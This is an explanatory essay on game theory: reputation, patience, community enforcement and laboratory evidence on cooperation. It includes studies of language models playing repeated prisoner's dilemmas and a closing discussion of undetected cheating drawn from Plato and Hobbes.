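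In the worst case, the six rounds of doubt come first. The seller gets 0 in those rounds and 2 in every later one, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. No equilibrium can give the seller less, because the seller can always choose to be honest in every round. Below about δ = 0.89, this minimum is less than the 1 point a round that the seller could get by always cheating.

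Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result. The long-lived player's commitment payoff is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a single action. If the short-lived players give any positive probability to a type that always takes the best action to commit to, then in every equilibrium the long-lived player's payoff has a lower bound that approaches the commitment payoff as δ approaches 1.

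For a single patient player, this largely solves the problem of too many equilibria. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) points out that in games like the seller's, the commitment payoff is also the most the patient player can get in any equilibrium without the doubt. The doubt therefore selects the best equilibrium for that player. Even if customers start with a prior belief of one in a million, they can doubt an honest seller at most 19 times, and a seller with δ = 0.99 can still count on an average of 1.65.

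Customers only have to expect honest treatment next time. They needn't conclude that the seller is incorruptible, because they may think a self-interested seller would treat them honestly too. In the version above, customers see the seller's whole record, but *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which the guarantee holds however short their memories are.

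The result depends on customers who each buy only once. A long-term partner has to worry about what the other player would do after being trusted. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the example of a partner who suspects that the other player's good behaviour will last only until it is rewarded, and that punishment will follow. Years of good behaviour can't disprove this suspicion, because the partner has never offered the reward. In another example from the same lecture, two equally patient players get 1 each if both choose a certain option and 0 otherwise. Even if each has a small probability of being committed to that option, there are equilibria in which both average close to 0. So if reflection made everyone patient, this route to cooperation would lose the asymmetry in patience that its strongest result depends on.

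### Whichever reputation pays

In the seller's game, a reputation for honesty is profitable, but a reputation for complete honesty isn't the most profitable one. Mailath notes that customers still buy from a firm that honours slightly more than half its deals, chosen at random. Such a firm averages nearly 2.5 points, against 2 for one that is always honest. Its customers average about 1.5 points instead of 3, barely more than they would get from the cheap product. If customers think such a firm is possible, a sufficiently patient seller can secure close to 2.5 points by imitating it.

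In the chain-store game, the profitable reputation is for ruthlessness. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides, one town at a time, whether to open. If a rival opens, the chain can start a price war or share the market. Suppose each side loses 1 point in a price war, the rival gets 1 and the chain 0 if they share, and the chain gets 2 if the rival stays out.

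The chain has no reason to fight in the last town. Rasmusen explains that, by backward induction, every rival therefore enters and the chain never fights. The economist Reinhard Selten called this a paradox in 1978, because a chain that fought the first few rivals would surely frighten the next.

As with the prisoner's dilemma, a small doubt changes the prediction. Suppose rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is a type that always fights. In the last town, only that type would fight, so the rival stays out if it thinks the probability of facing that type is above one-half. In the town before, an ordinary chain would fight just often enough for a price war to raise this probability to one-half. The total chance of a price war there is then twice the current probability, so the rival stays out if the current probability is above one-quarter.

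The threshold halves again with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 1/128, or about 0.8%, and with six left it is about 1.6%. Rivals who start with a 1% belief therefore stay out of the first 14 towns. If the chain had shops in a thousand towns, they would stay out of all but the last six.

The same theorem applies to the patient player in both games. Patience lets an agent benefit from a reputation, and the payoffs determine whether the agent wants to be known as honest, as honest slightly more than half the time, or as vicious. A reputation for kindness can even be useless. In his lecture, Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the chain always shares the market would change nothing, because rivals already expect an ordinary chain to share.

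### What the community has to know

The seller's customers could all see the same record. When everyone deals with everyone else, people may know much less about each other, and game theorists have asked how little they can know and still cooperate.

At one extreme, each person knows only what has happened to them. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied a large population in which players meet at random and can't recognise one another. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if punishment is contagious. Everyone cooperates until a partner defects against them, and then defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, so defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the person who started it.

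The number of defectors at first roughly doubles each round, so cooperation collapses quickly. In a town of 1,000 people with the usual payoffs, someone who starts to cheat meets mostly cooperators for about ten rounds, and cheating stops being worthwhile once δ reaches about 0.93. In a city of a million, the threshold is only about 0.965. It is harder to ensure that victims pass the punishment on, because a very patient victim might prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating to delay a collapse that will hurt them too. Ellison shows that such an equilibrium exists without excessive patience and survives small amounts of noise.

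It is less secure against people who defect whatever the incentives. If one person in that town of 1,000 always defects, cooperation starts to collapse in the first round, and after a dozen rounds fewer than one person in fifty still cooperates. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that once a model allows for a few such people, a community needs sanctions aimed at individuals, which require a great deal of information and communication. Acemoglu and Wolitzky similarly write in *Sustaining Cooperation* that small groups can see who cheated and exclude that person, while models of large groups have relied on contagion.

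Labels are one way to direct punishment at the person who cheated. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a folk theorem for people who change partners but carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates by a fixed rule. With labels, any mutually beneficial outcome can be an equilibrium. For example, someone who cheats a partner in good standing might lose their own standing for ten rounds, during which others can defect against them without losing theirs. A stranger then needs to know only that person's current label. But whoever updates the label has to know what both people did and what labels they carried.

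In a related mechanism, which biologists call indirect reciprocity, a person who helps one stranger later gets help from another who has heard about it. In a 1998 model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, each individual has an image score that rises with every act of help and falls with every refusal, and others help only those whose score is high enough. Suppose the helper gives up *c* and the recipient gains *b*. Someone who refuses to help keeps *c* now but may lose *b* later, if the next potential helper knows their score. Cooperation can survive only if the probability of knowing someone's score exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 20% when *b* is five times *c*.

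An image score requires less information than Kandori's labels, since it counts only what a person did. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat therefore gets a lower score, which discourages people from punishing cheats. Wolitzky notes in a survey that how much cooperation is possible often depends on whether people know only a partner's past actions or also the context of those actions. Wolitzky adds that the biological models mostly compare a few strategies chosen in advance, so they do not show how much cooperation people could sustain if they could choose any strategy.

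### How a record fades

Customers often see a result and have to guess at the conduct behind it. Suppose a careful cook produces a good meal 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. A diner believes there is a 99.9% chance that the cook is always careful and a 0.1% chance that the cook is always careless. After a bad meal, the diner will still be 99.5% sure that the cook is careful. A cook with that reputation loses almost nothing by being careless tonight.

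Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such reputations don't last. A self-interested cook keeps giving in to the temptation, perhaps rarely, and the bad meals add up until diners are practically certain that the cook is not the committed type. The theorem covers any reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round, provided that every result is possible whatever the cook does and that enough results would reveal how the cook behaves. A reputation can last for ever when diners observe the cook's conduct directly, because a single lapse would expose the cook.

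This is compatible with the guarantee for patient players, which concerns the average payoff counted from the start. A cook with δ = 0.99 puts 98% of the weight on the first 400 rounds, so losing a reputation after that has little effect on the average. With the payoffs in the seller's table and these chances of a good meal, a cook whom everyone knew to be self-interested could average at most 1.75. If diners have a little doubt about that, a sufficiently patient cook can expect an average close to 2 at the outset, but the cook's payoffs eventually fall back to 1.75 or less, and late diners are worse off than early ones.

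Reputations can last if something keeps renewing people's doubt about a player's type. Cripps and colleagues suggest a chance in each round that the type changes, as when a restaurant might have a new owner. Forgetting can also renew the doubt, but in a model described in Wolitzky's lecture, it leads to repeated abuse. Customers in the model see only a limited number of past periods, and they trust a seller a little more with each period since the last abuse. A seller whose visible record has become completely clean always abuses that trust, and the cycle starts again.

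### Anonymity and fresh starts

A record also works only if others can tell whose it is. Wolitzky's survey describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which subjects decided how much money to give to another person. Subjects were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient could not see who they were, but gave substantially more to their own group when the recipient could. The experimenters took this difference as a sign that people expect sanctions from within their group, and found little evidence that subjects were more altruistic towards their own group.

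Online markets attach ratings to accounts, which creates other difficulties. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. A buyer who had been cheated might therefore keep quiet for fear of retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers, but sellers could still close an account and open another. If opening a new account is free, no one can be punished more harshly than by being treated as a newcomer, because anyone treated worse can start again.

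*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies what cooperation is possible when anonymous pairs play a repeated game and either player can leave at any time for a new partner who knows nothing about them. If partners cooperate from the first round, a player can defect, leave and do the same to each new partner forever. The solution is to start every new relationship with some low-payoff rounds, called hazing.

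With the usual payoffs, suppose new partners defect against each other for *m* rounds and then cooperate for good. A cheat who leaves after each betrayal gets *m* points from the opening rounds with each new partner and 5 from the betrayal. If *m* = 1, the cheat averages exactly 3 points per round, the same as steady cooperation, so any discounting makes cheating worthwhile. If *m* = 2, the average falls to 2.33. Cooperation is then stable if δ(2 − δ²) ≥ 1, which holds for δ of about 0.62 or more, not much above the 0.5 that grim trigger requires when partners can never leave.

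Honest newcomers, too, forgo 2 points in each of the two bad rounds, and have to do so again whenever a relationship ends through no fault of their own. Fleischmann and colleagues also show that, in one of their games, the hazing that deters cheats with the smallest loss falls more heavily on one partner than on the other.

### Patience needs a record that survives

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models a population in which each person has only two encounters in a lifetime, one when young with an old partner and one when old with a young partner. No pair ever meets twice. Someone who defects against a cooperator when young may carry a mark into old age, which only the next partner sees. Some people are honest and always cooperate with an unmarked partner. The rest are strategic, and they all defect when old because they have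 no later encounters. Li and Lukyanov ask whether a strategic young person will cooperate to reach old age unmarked.

Mutual cooperation gives each person 1, mutual defection gives 0, and defecting against a cooperator gives *b*. Cooperating with a defector loses a person between 0 and 1, and the amount varies by person. If *b* = 1.5 and 40% of the population is honest, combining Li and Lukyanov's formulas for discounting and for erased records gives the share of strategic young people who cooperate with an unmarked partner.

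| | Marks always last | One mark in ten is erased |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 41% | 17% |
| δ = 0.9 | 19% | 0% |
| δ = 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

How strongly a mark deters a young person depends on their patience, δ, multiplied by the chance that the mark survives. In this example, the product has to exceed about 0.83 for any strategic person to cooperate. If δ is 0.9 and one mark in ten is erased, the product is 0.81, so all strategic people defect. If either δ or the chance of survival is 0, they all defect regardless of the other.

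With a stronger temptation, the outcome also depends on what people expect of one another. If *b* is 3 and 60% are honest, it is an equilibrium for all the strategic young to cooperate with unmarked partners, and also an equilibrium for none to. They reach the first if they start out expecting more than about 24% of the others to cooperate, and the second if they expect fewer to.

Strategic cooperation in this model also depends on some people being honest regardless of incentives. With *b* = 1.5, they must make up more than a third of the population. Otherwise, an unmarked person meets too little cooperation in old age to make a clean record worth keeping, and every strategic person defects, even at δ = 1.

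## What happens when the future is made longer

In the formulas, a high δ can mean either that a player is patient or that the player is likely to meet the same partner again. Experiments can separate the two. Researchers can raise the chance of another round and see whether people cooperate more. Patience is harder to set, so researchers usually measure it and compare it with how much people cooperate. There is strong evidence that raising the chance of another round increases cooperation, but the evidence that patient people cooperate more is weaker and mixed.

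### Rolling a die after every round

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students in Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the students knew this. Without these controls, a rise in cooperation might only have meant that people cooperate more in longer games.

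No two students met in more than one game. Dal Bó also arranged the pairings so that nothing a student did in one game could affect how later partners behaved, which ruled out reputation and contagious punishment.

The students cooperated more when the expected future was longer. They cooperated in 9% of choices when there would be no further round, in just over 27% when the chance of another round was 0.5, and in 38% when it was 0.75. These figures leave out the first three games of each kind, when the students were still learning. The same students played at all three probabilities, so the increase can't come from differences between people.

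The table gives cooperation in the first round, when students in both kinds of session could expect the same number of rounds.

| Expected number of rounds | Random ending | Known last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

Students cooperated more in longer games even when everyone knew which round would be last, but they cooperated still more when the game was open-ended. Over all rounds, they cooperated 38% of the time in open-ended games averaging four rounds and about 21% in games of exactly four rounds.

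The chance of another round made more difference as students gained experience. With no chance of another round, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth, while with a 0.75 chance it rose from 40% to 46%. This suggests that students in the open-ended games did not cooperate only because they were confused, since they should then have stopped as they learned.

Earlier experiments had given less consistent results. Roth and Murnighan found that first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 30% to 36% as the continuation probability went from 0.105 to 0.5 to 0.895. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the rates were 18%, 37% and 29%. Dal Bó points out that in both experiments the subjects were really playing against the experimenter, and that their pay was not proportional to the points they won.

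### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Even at a continuation probability of 0.75, most choices in the Los Angeles experiment were defections. This is partly because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and a player has to choose a first move without knowing which equilibrium the partner expects.

Dal Bó used two payoff tables with different thresholds for cooperation. In both, a lone defector got 100 points (T) and the other player got 10. In the first table, mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points (R) and mutual defection gave each 35 (P). In the second, these payoffs were 75 and 45. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability, δ, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.54 for the first table and 0.45 for the second. At a continuation probability of 0.5, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only with the second table.

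The students' behaviour differed as the theory predicts. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second. But 19% is low for a game in which two self-interested players could cooperate throughout.

The grim-trigger condition assumes that the partner will cooperate, so it doesn't include S, the payoff from cooperating when the partner defects. If the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or permanent defection, the earlier comparison of those two strategies gives a stricter condition.

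For any payoffs, grim trigger is at least as good when its values against the two kinds of partner add up to at least as much as those of always defecting:

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The term δP/(1 − δ) appears on both sides and cancels. Multiplying the rest by 1 − δ gives R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S) = (5 + 1 − 0 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.6.

The gap between this threshold and the 0.5 for grim trigger depends on how many points a cheated player gets. If a cheated player lost 5 points instead of getting 0, the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.5 and the stricter one would rise to 0.8.

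The stricter threshold is 0.67 for both of Dal Bó's tables. At a continuation probability of 0.5, a student with the second table had to be about 88% sure of meeting a grim-trigger player for cooperation to be the better choice. At 0.75, being about 31% sure was enough with the first table and 35% with the second. In those games 46% of first moves were cooperative, so starting with cooperation was probably a reasonable choice, though a little over half of the students' first moves were still defections.

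In 2018 Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed experiments of this kind and reanalysed the combined data. They concluded that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that cooperation rates become high only when cooperating is worthwhile even for someone who quite doubts that their partner will cooperate.

This supports the premise that cooperation benefits agents who expect to meet again. A longer future makes people cooperate more, even when nothing about them has changed. But many still defect when the future is just long enough to make cooperation possible.

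### Delaying the payoffs

Researchers can't easily make people more patient, but they can pay them later, so that any impatience matters more. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) reviews several experiments that did this. In one, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma received their earnings from successive rounds over weeks or months, instead of all at once at the end of the session. They cooperated less when the delays were longer.

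Another experiment used a public goods game, in which each person can keep some money or pay it into an account that benefits the whole group. People contributed substantially less when the benefits to the group were delayed by a year, and more when the money they kept for themselves was delayed by a year.

Because the experimenters chose the delays, these results are evidence that discounting causes the change in cooperation. The public goods game also shows that patience favours cooperation only when the payoff from cooperating comes later than the selfish payoff. Impatience discouraged cooperation when people had to give up money now for a later benefit, and encouraged it when they had to wait for the selfish payoff.

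Some delays have little effect. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Delaying the second player's decision by a day or by three weeks did not much change the amounts sent or returned.

Patience can also help a person get a larger share, because a patient bargainer can hold out for a better offer. In a bargaining experiment in the same review, each rejected offer postponed the payment. Players who faced longer delays made less demanding proposals and ended up with worse deals, because they had more to lose by waiting.

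### Do patient people cooperate more?

In *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation in which people help someone now because that person may return the favour later. They had 297 adults in Britain each complete ten tasks that measured planning, patience, attitudes to risk and this kind of cooperation.

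The three cooperation games were:

- A helping game, in which participants could give up an item that they might need themselves. The score was how much more they helped partners who might be able to return the help than partners who clearly could not.
- A centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing lets the payoffs grow, but a player who continues gets less if the other then stops.
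- A trust game. The score was how much more a participant sent when the partner could return money than when the partner could not.

The scores for the helping and trust games subtract what people gave when they could expect nothing back, so they measure cooperation as an investment and leave out most giving out of generosity.

One patience task was a questionnaire that offered smaller sums today or larger sums later. In another, participants could take a small reward at once or wait while coins arrived at one a minute. In the third, they chose whether to send a boat to a nearby island or to a distant one with a larger reward. The planning task was a puzzle that required moving coloured balls into a target arrangement in as few steps as possible.

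| | Helping game | Centipede game | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience: questionnaire | No clear link | No clear link | More patient, more cooperative |
| Patience: waiting for coins | More patient, more cooperative (just short of significance) | More patient, more cooperative, among those who cooperated at some moves | No clear link |
| Patience: boat | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
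| Planning | Better planners cooperated less | No clear link | No clear link |

Keupp and colleagues conclude that patience was linked to cooperation in all three games. That is true if one counts the result that narrowly missed significance, but no single measure of patience was linked to cooperation in all three, and six of the nine possible links were not found.

The links that did appear were small. Someone who was one standard deviation more patient on the questionnaire scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher in the trust game. The equivalent figure for waiting and the helping game was 0.12. All seven measures of planning, patience and risk together explained about 10% of the variation in the helping game and 5% in the trust game.

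Scores in the three cooperation games also hardly correlated with one another, so someone who invested in a partner in one game was not especially likely to do so in the next. The partners' moves were pre-programmed, and most participants sent the same amount in the trust game whether or not the partner could return anything, which left little variation for patience to explain.

Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the planning puzzle scored about 0.12 standard deviations lower in the helping game. The researchers had predicted the opposite, though the result was barely significant. But in an earlier study, children who were better at thinking about the future invested more in partners who could later share with them.

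Keupp and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile these findings. Investing in a partner may require thinking only one step ahead, which nearly all adults can do, so further planning ability would make no difference. Or good planners may use backward induction, foreseeing that the partner will have no reason to repay them once the game is nearly over.

If this result holds up, reflection might make agents more far-sighted without increasing cooperation at all, because they could plan more steps ahead without becoming more patient.

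### Impatience and spite

Patience is also associated with gentler behaviour between players who will not interact again. In *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015) visited 713 residents of Granada, Spain, at home and had them play the ultimatum game once. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Every participant both offered a share and named the smallest share they would accept.

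Earlier research had found that impatient people reject low offers more often. One explanation was that they act on an immediate urge to punish unfairness, while patient people take the money. If so, impatient people should make fair offers themselves.

The average offer was 46% of the total, and the average minimum demand was 35%. The most impatient participants offered about 4 percentage points less than the most patient ones and demanded about 6 points more. Together, these differences narrowed the room for agreement by 10 points, or 0.43 standard deviations, after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income, education, mathematical ability and attitude to risk.

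This behaviour lowered the expected payoffs of the people they played with but did not significantly affect their own. Espín and colleagues therefore attribute it to spite, a wish for others to get less, rather than to fairness or a failure to work out what would earn them more.

The game had no second round, so patient players could not have been protecting a relationship with their partner. The result fits the view that patient people differ from impatient people in what they want for others, as well as in how well they calculate. It doesn't show how the difference arose. Patient people may have learned kinder habits from long relationships elsewhere, or a secure upbringing may have made them both patient and well disposed towards others.

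The same problem affects the study by Keupp and colleagues. They note that people with more money may find it easier both to wait and to risk an investment in someone else, but they couldn't check this because they didn't collect data on income.

Comparing people also doesn't show whether someone who became more patient would become more cooperative, which the argument about reflection requires. A correlation between patience and cooperation across several hundred people is consistent with this, but it could also arise if neither trait influenced the other.

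A related difficulty in animal research is that "impulsive" can mean different things. In *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, Chia and Dubois (2017) tested whether zebra finches could walk round a transparent cylinder to reach the seeds inside, or kept bumping into it. They then formed two pairs of self-controlled birds and two pairs of impulsive ones, and had the partners take turns in a prisoner's dilemma for food.

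The self-controlled pairs cooperated in 41% of choices and the impulsive pairs in 27%. After both partners cooperated, self-controlled birds cooperated again 71% of the time and impulsive birds 37%. The impulsive birds cooperated about 30% of the time whatever their partner had just done, while the self-controlled birds usually cooperated after their partner cooperated and sometimes after it defected.

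With two pairs in each group, some other difference between the pairs could easily explain this. The cylinder test also measures whether a bird can hold back an automatic movement, which is not the same as how much it values later food. Chia and Dubois suggest that impulsive birds may have poorer working memory and so be unable to respond to what their partner did. If so, they cooperated less because they could not use a strategy like tit for tat, and making them more patient would not have helped. The blue jay experiment by Stephens and colleagues is better evidence about patience, because collecting the food in a box changed when the birds could eat without changing their abilities.

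### Telling a language model how long the game will last

A researcher can change the time horizon stated to a language model by editing a sentence in its instructions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with the usual payoffs. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

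Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of another round was 0.9, in 77% when it was 0.75 and in 2% when it was 0.25. With these payoffs, the first two probabilities are above the stricter threshold of 0.6, and the third is below the 0.5 needed for grim trigger. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three probabilities, so it cooperated most when the future was shortest. It was eliminated from the 0.25 tournament by the third phase.

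Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The rates also depend on which players were left. By the fourth phase of the shortest tournament, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, so a Gemini agent mostly played other defectors.

The models often mentioned the chance of the match ending when they explained their moves, but they sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one match, Gemini defected, citing the 25% chance of the match ending as a reason to maximise its short-term points. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit for tat, against which steady cooperation earns more at that probability, although Gemini had not been told its opponent's strategy.

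*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied the discount factor, δ, in a game where no pair of agents met twice. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another gained 5, and the recipient then posted a public message about what the first agent had done. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own discounted total. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.2. The table gives the share of choices in which each model cooperated, averaged over five runs.

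| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |

The first two models follow the theory closely. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears twice, and it responded more sharply to the discount factor when it reasoned at length before choosing. GPT-4o mini cooperated at every discount factor, and in 96% of choices when the instructions specified the last round. Some of the other averages are uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

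When the recipients could not post messages, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the first four in the table) never cooperated, even at a discount factor (δ) of 0.99. This agrees with reputation theory, in which patience supports cooperation only if later partners can find out what an agent did.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, left the game unchanged and added only a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The models played a known total of 30 rounds against programmed opponents that were either generous or extortionate. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, cooperated with the generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with the extortionate ones. With the reminder, the difference rose to 80 points, mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous opponents. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated slightly more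 with the extortionate opponents, and the reminder had almost no effect.

The instructions had already told both models to maximise their total score. In its written reasoning, Qwen often calculated the expected payoff of only the current round, where defection always scores higher. Against the generous opponents, however, cooperating is the best move in every round but the last. The reminder seems to have made the model plan further ahead rather than made it more patient. Jung and colleagues tried the reminder on only two models, so it is unclear how common this response is.

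These experiments differ in whether the stated horizon was real. In the tournaments, matches ended at the stated rate, so a model that defected early could lose points it would otherwise have won. In the game with public messages, the discount factor appeared only in the instructions. Every game lasted 36 rounds, and later points were worth the same whether the agents had been told to use 0.1 or 0.99.

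A model that responds correctly to a stated discount factor has worked out what an agent with that horizon should do, just as an accountant can advise a less patient client. This ability is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model has aims that extend beyond the game, or how much weight it would give to later results if it did. The students in Los Angeles, by contrast, had a personal stake in the game because they earned between $12 and $26, depending on how they and their partners played.

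## Cooperation as a means and cooperation as an end

Two students who cooperate in every round of a laboratory game may do so for different reasons. One may only want to earn as much as possible, while the other may also want the partner to do well and would be reluctant to cheat even if cheating were profitable.

Cooperation is instrumental when an agent chooses it only because it serves some other goal. That goal needn't be selfish. A fundraiser's cooperation with donors is instrumental if she keeps her word to them only so that they will keep funding a children's hospital. An agent has a cooperative preference if it wants others to do well or wants to deal fairly with them, and would still want this even if it served none of the agent's other goals.

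Wanting others to do well differs from wanting to deal fairly with them. Someone who cares about fairness may repay a billionaire who would never miss the money. A person can also help someone both for that person's sake and as a means to something else, as when a doctor wants the patient to recover and also wants the fee.

### When both motives lead to the same behaviour

Suppose Rose cares only about her own points and has a discount factor of 0.9, while Bill wants to deal fairly with anyone who deals fairly with him. If Rose cheats, Bill will permanently stop cooperating. Rose is patient enough for this threat to deter her, so she cooperates. Bill would cooperate with her whatever his discount factor. Because both cooperate in every round, an observer couldn't tell which of them has the cooperative preference, even after a thousand rounds.

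Even a defection might not reveal whether a player values cooperation as an end or only as a means. If Rose defected by accident, Bill would stop cooperating because he doesn't think he owes a cheat fair treatment. A self-interested player using grim trigger would stop too. Only someone who wanted the partner to do well regardless of the partner's conduct would keep cooperating.

Players also face the difficulty of telling whether a partner is cooperating as a means or as an end. In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had people play a trust game twice. Some pairs knew from the start that they would meet again, and for others the second meeting came as a surprise. Only the pairs who knew could return a favour in the first meeting as an investment in the second. The players anticipated this strategic behaviour and rewarded partners who had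 returned trust without expecting to meet again.

The two motives come apart when an agent's later payoffs don't depend on what it does now. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting gains 2 points at once. Let V₁ be the value, counted from the next round, of what follows if the agent cooperates, and V₂ the value of what follows if it defects. A purely self-interested agent cooperates only if

δ(V₁ − V₂) ≥ 2.

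In four cases V₁ and V₂ are equal, so the left side is zero however patient the agent is:

- **A known last round.** There are no later payoffs to lose.
- **A defection nobody will detect.** The partner will carry on as if the agent had cooperated.
- **A stranger met once.** The two will never deal with each other again, and the stranger can't warn anyone else.
- **A partner who has lost the power to respond.** The partner knows about the defection but has no way to make the agent worse off, alone or with help.

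An agent with a strong enough cooperative preference would cooperate in all four cases. But a weaker preference may not outweigh the temptation of 2 points, so an agent that defects in one of these cases may still care somewhat about its partner.

### Cheating that nobody detects

Most cheating carries some risk of discovery. Suppose that each time Rose cheats, Bill finds out with probability *q* and then defects for ever. Otherwise he notices nothing and keeps cooperating. (He can't simply be counting his points, because he would notice getting 0 instead of 3. He might be a customer whose bag of flour is slightly underweight, and who learns this only if he happens to weigh it.)

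If Rose cheats once and is honest afterwards, she gets 5 points now. From the next round on, she gets 1 point a round with probability *q* and 3 points a round with probability 1 − *q*. Honesty is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[q + 3(1 − q)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(3 − 2q), and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

The threshold is the same if she plans to cheat in every round until Bill catches her. It is 0.5 if detection is certain, about 0.91 if *q* is 0.1, and about 0.99 if *q* is 0.01. If *q* is 0, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Rose's average horizon, 1/(1 − δ), has to be at least 1 + 1/*q* rounds, which is 11 rounds if *q* is 0.1 and 101 rounds if *q* is 0.01.

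A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. If detection makes Rose lose *L* points in each later round instead of 2, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(2 + qL). The table gives the lowest discount factor at which she stays honest.

| Chance of detection | Detection costs 2 points a round | Detection costs 100 points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
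| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0 | None is enough | None is enough |

When there is no chance of detection, the size of the punishment makes no difference. Philosophers debated that case long before the formula existed.

### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates says that people should value justice both for itself and for its results, as they value health. His companion Glaucon replies that most people think of justice as they think of medical treatment, which they would avoid if they could get the results without it.

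To support this view, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, they would end up behaving alike. On this account, justice began as a bargain among people who wanted to wrong others but were more afraid of being wronged, and anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would have been mad to agree to it.

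Glaucon concedes that justice is worthwhile for people without a ring. He isn't convinced by the argument, and wants Socrates to show that a just man is better off than an unjust one even if each has the other's reputation. Socrates answers that injustice disorders the wrongdoer's soul, which harms him whether or not he is found out. This gives someone with a ring a reason to be just, but whether such people would behave justly is a separate, psychological question.

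In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes discusses a similar challenge from a character he calls the Foole, who holds that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes accepts that the question is whether keeping an agreement benefits the person who has to keep it. He argues that it does when the other side has already done its part or some power can enforce the agreement.

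Hobbes's reason is that nobody can survive alone among potential enemies, so everyone needs allies, and a group will not protect someone it knows breaks agreements. A cheat can therefore remain in a group only "by the errour of them that receive him", and no one can reasonably stake their safety on other people's errors. Hobbes concedes that a cheat may come out ahead by luck, but he argues that an unforeseeable good outcome doesn't make cheating wise.

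This is a strong argument against most cheating, because an agent that lost all its allies would lose far more than 2 points a round. If detection means losing 2 points a round, an agent with δ = 0.9 stays honest only if the chance of detection is at least about 11%. If it means losing 100, a chance of about 0.2% is enough. The risk of discovery makes the Foole's opportunities much rarer, but the argument doesn't cover cases with no such risk.

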